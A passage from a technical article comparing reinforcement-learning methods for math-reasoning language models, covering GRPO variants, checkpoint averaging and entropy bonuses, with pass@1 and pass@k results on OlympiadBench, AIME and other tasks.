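Unlike GRPO, the method also learns from groups in which every rollout fails, because each wrong rollout gets a reward of −1 with no group average subtracted. The experiments reduce the weight of correct rollouts to 0.3. The next table compares this method with simpler changes on OlympiadBench, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Every training run in the table gives correct rollouts less weight.

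| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.5% | 78.5% |
| 20 epochs on all problems | 38.5% | 73.7% |
| Stopping after 5 epochs | 36.3% | 77.4% |
| Skipping problems with at least 6 of 8 correct | 37.9% | 77.2% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1% | 78.5% |

The simple rule of skipping problems with six correct rollouts gets most of the benefit here and lowers pass@1 by only 0.6 points, but on Minerva it lowers pass@1 by 3.9 points. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the full method lowered pass@1 by 1.9 points on MATH-500, 2.5 on OlympiadBench and 0.9 on AIME 2025. Its largest gain in pass@256 was on AIME 2025, where it reached 63.3% compared with GRPO's 46.7%, a difference of five problems out of 30.

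Chen and colleagues acknowledge the drop in pass@1 and note that they used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters. The experiments on UCPO, F-GRPO, differential smoothing and outcome bonuses also used models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how well these methods work on much larger models.

### Averaging with an earlier checkpoint

A developer can also combine a late checkpoint with an earlier one that gives more varied answers. The new parameters are

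w = δ × w_early + (1 − δ) × w_late

Dang and colleagues mostly set δ to one half, which averages the two models' parameters rather than their answers. Suppose the parameters were simply the scores of a softmax, the early model had the probabilities in our example, and the late model gave the common solution 90%, the rare one 1% and wrong answers 9%. Averaging the scores would then raise the rare solution from 1% to 3.7% but lower accuracy from 91% to 75%.

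Dang and colleagues averaged early and late checkpoints of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B from supervised training on mathematics. At suitable values of δ, the averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. Averaging made success more even across problems and reduced the average error. Raising the sampling temperature also made success more even, but it increased the average error.

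These experiments averaged the models before reinforcement learning. GRPO then reached a higher pass@1 with less data when it started from the averaged model than when it started from either an early or a late checkpoint. This supports averaging before RLVR, but doesn't test whether averaging afterwards can restore lost diversity. The evidence for that comes from Zhou and Li's Countdown experiment, where blending in an earlier checkpoint recovered some lost solutions without reducing accuracy.

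### When to leave narrowing alone

Extra variety helps little on a task with few correct solutions. Gai and colleagues counted the distinct correct solutions to 200 problems from each of four tasks and measured how an entropy bonus changed pass@8.

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves logic puzzles | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
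| Countdown-3 | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

Four tasks are too few to establish a threshold, and methods that target only correct answers should do less damage than this bonus. Still, the pattern suggests that developers should find out how many solutions a task has before they try to preserve them.

The choice of method also depends on how people will use the model. Someone who takes a single answer and can't check it benefits from a higher pass@1 but not from a higher pass@64. With the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, that person would do two percentage points better with GRPO than with UCPO. Someone with a proof checker or a good set of software tests can try 64 answers and keep one that passes, so they would do better with UCPO.

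Some tasks call for the same answer every time, even when several would be valid. For example, a company that uses a model to enter invoices wants one date format. A developer who needs both reliability and search can keep two checkpoints from one run. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, the 20-epoch model was better for single answers on OlympiadBench, and the 5-epoch model was better for 256 attempts.
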